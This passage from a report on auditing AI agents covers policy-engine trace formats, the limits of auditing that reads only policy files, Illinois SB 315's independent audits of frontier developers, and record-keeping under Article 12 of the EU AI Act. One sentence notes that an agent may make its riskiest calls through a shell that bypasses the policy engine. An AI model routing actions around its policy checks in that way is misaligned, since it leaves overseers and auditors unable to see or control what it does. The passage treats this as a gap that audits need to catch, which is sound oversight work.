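Common record formats would also help. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal from a group that works on Kubernetes, has each trace record the rule that decided a request. If no rule allowed the request, the trace should contain an entry called `default-deny`, marked as implicit. In Kanno's AgentCore trace, the same situation appears as an empty list and the phrase "no determining policies". With a common format, an auditor with twenty clients could search for the same field at each one instead of learning how each records a refusal.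 The auditor could also reuse tests, such as a $9,000 transfer to a fake bank, at every client. AuthZEN already gives hosts and engines a shared request format, but not shared names for the facts in a request.

The main objection is about how auditors spend their time. Comparing two Cedar policies takes less than a second and gives a definite answer, while finding out which programs have the bank's password takes interviews and may leave the answer uncertain. An auditor with ten days and a fixed fee will be tempted to report thoroughly on the policy files and write a short paragraph about everything else, even though the agent may be making its riskiest calls through a shell that bypasses the engine.

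The audited company also controls almost all of the evidence. It writes the rules, supplies the facts to the engine, and chooses which decisions to log and what to mask. HoneyHive, which sells monitoring tools and supports ACS, argues in a statement on Microsoft's site that controls must be verifiable in production, "not just declared on paper".

Companies write their own accounts, so financial auditors often ask the bank directly for the balance. An agent's auditor can similarly start with the bank statement and the mail server, then read the policy files. A standard policy layer helps a good deal here, because the auditor can trace each payment to a decision and replay it. If the auditor checks only the policy files, the layer mostly makes a weak audit look rigorous.

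Companies have used Rego in cloud computing for years, but their experience applies only in part to agents. A cloud auditor can often inspect the result directly, for example by checking whether a storage folder is open to the public, but a transfer made by an agent is over in seconds and leaves only records. Research on agents is at an early stage. The ODI's *Machine-readable governance*, published in September 2026, announces a project to test whether rules such as limits on the purpose of data use can be written in existing machine-readable vocabularies and enforced when an agent uses the data. The project plans to produce worked examples with practitioners and review current approaches.

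### What the law requires

Illinois has the first US state law that requires outside audits of AI developers. The law, SB 315, requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Cooley (2026), these developers are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

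The auditor examines the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit more narrowly, as covering the act's requirements that each large developer publish and follow a safety framework. The audit doesn't cover a supplier-payments agent at an ordinary company. Even at a frontier developer, the law doesn't appear to require an auditor to look at rules for individual tool calls. But if a developer promised in its framework that a policy engine would check its internal agents, the auditor would have a reason to ask whether it did.

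The law has firmer rules on access and independence than most of the technical standards do. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The auditor's pay can't depend on the result, and apart from that pay, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The public gets a high-level summary within 30 days. The developer must keep each unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, according to DLA Piper (2026). Giving the auditor full access and everyone else a summary would also suit decision logs.

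DLA Piper also describes a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license the organizations that audit large frontier developers.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act is more relevant to the payments agent's decision log because it concerns records of what a system does. It requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system after its release and in use.

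These duties haven't started. An amendment moved the start date for systems in the act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The date for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as machinery, is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk under either list, but one that decides whether individuals can get a loan probably is.

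The appliedAI Institute points out that the act doesn't specify which data to record, even for a high-risk agent. Article 12 doesn't mention policy engines, tool calls or replay. A company might try to comply by recording the five fields in Microsoft's adapter contract. A regulator could object that a payment log without amounts is of little use for identifying risks. That seems the better reading, but the article doesn't settle the question.

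The retention period is also short for an annual audit. Companies that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Ben, who writes for the software vendor Grepture. A company that kept them for only six months could have deleted everything from before June by the time an auditor arrived in December. Ben advises companies to start logging well before the duty applies, because they can write missing paperwork later but can't reconstruct logs they never made.
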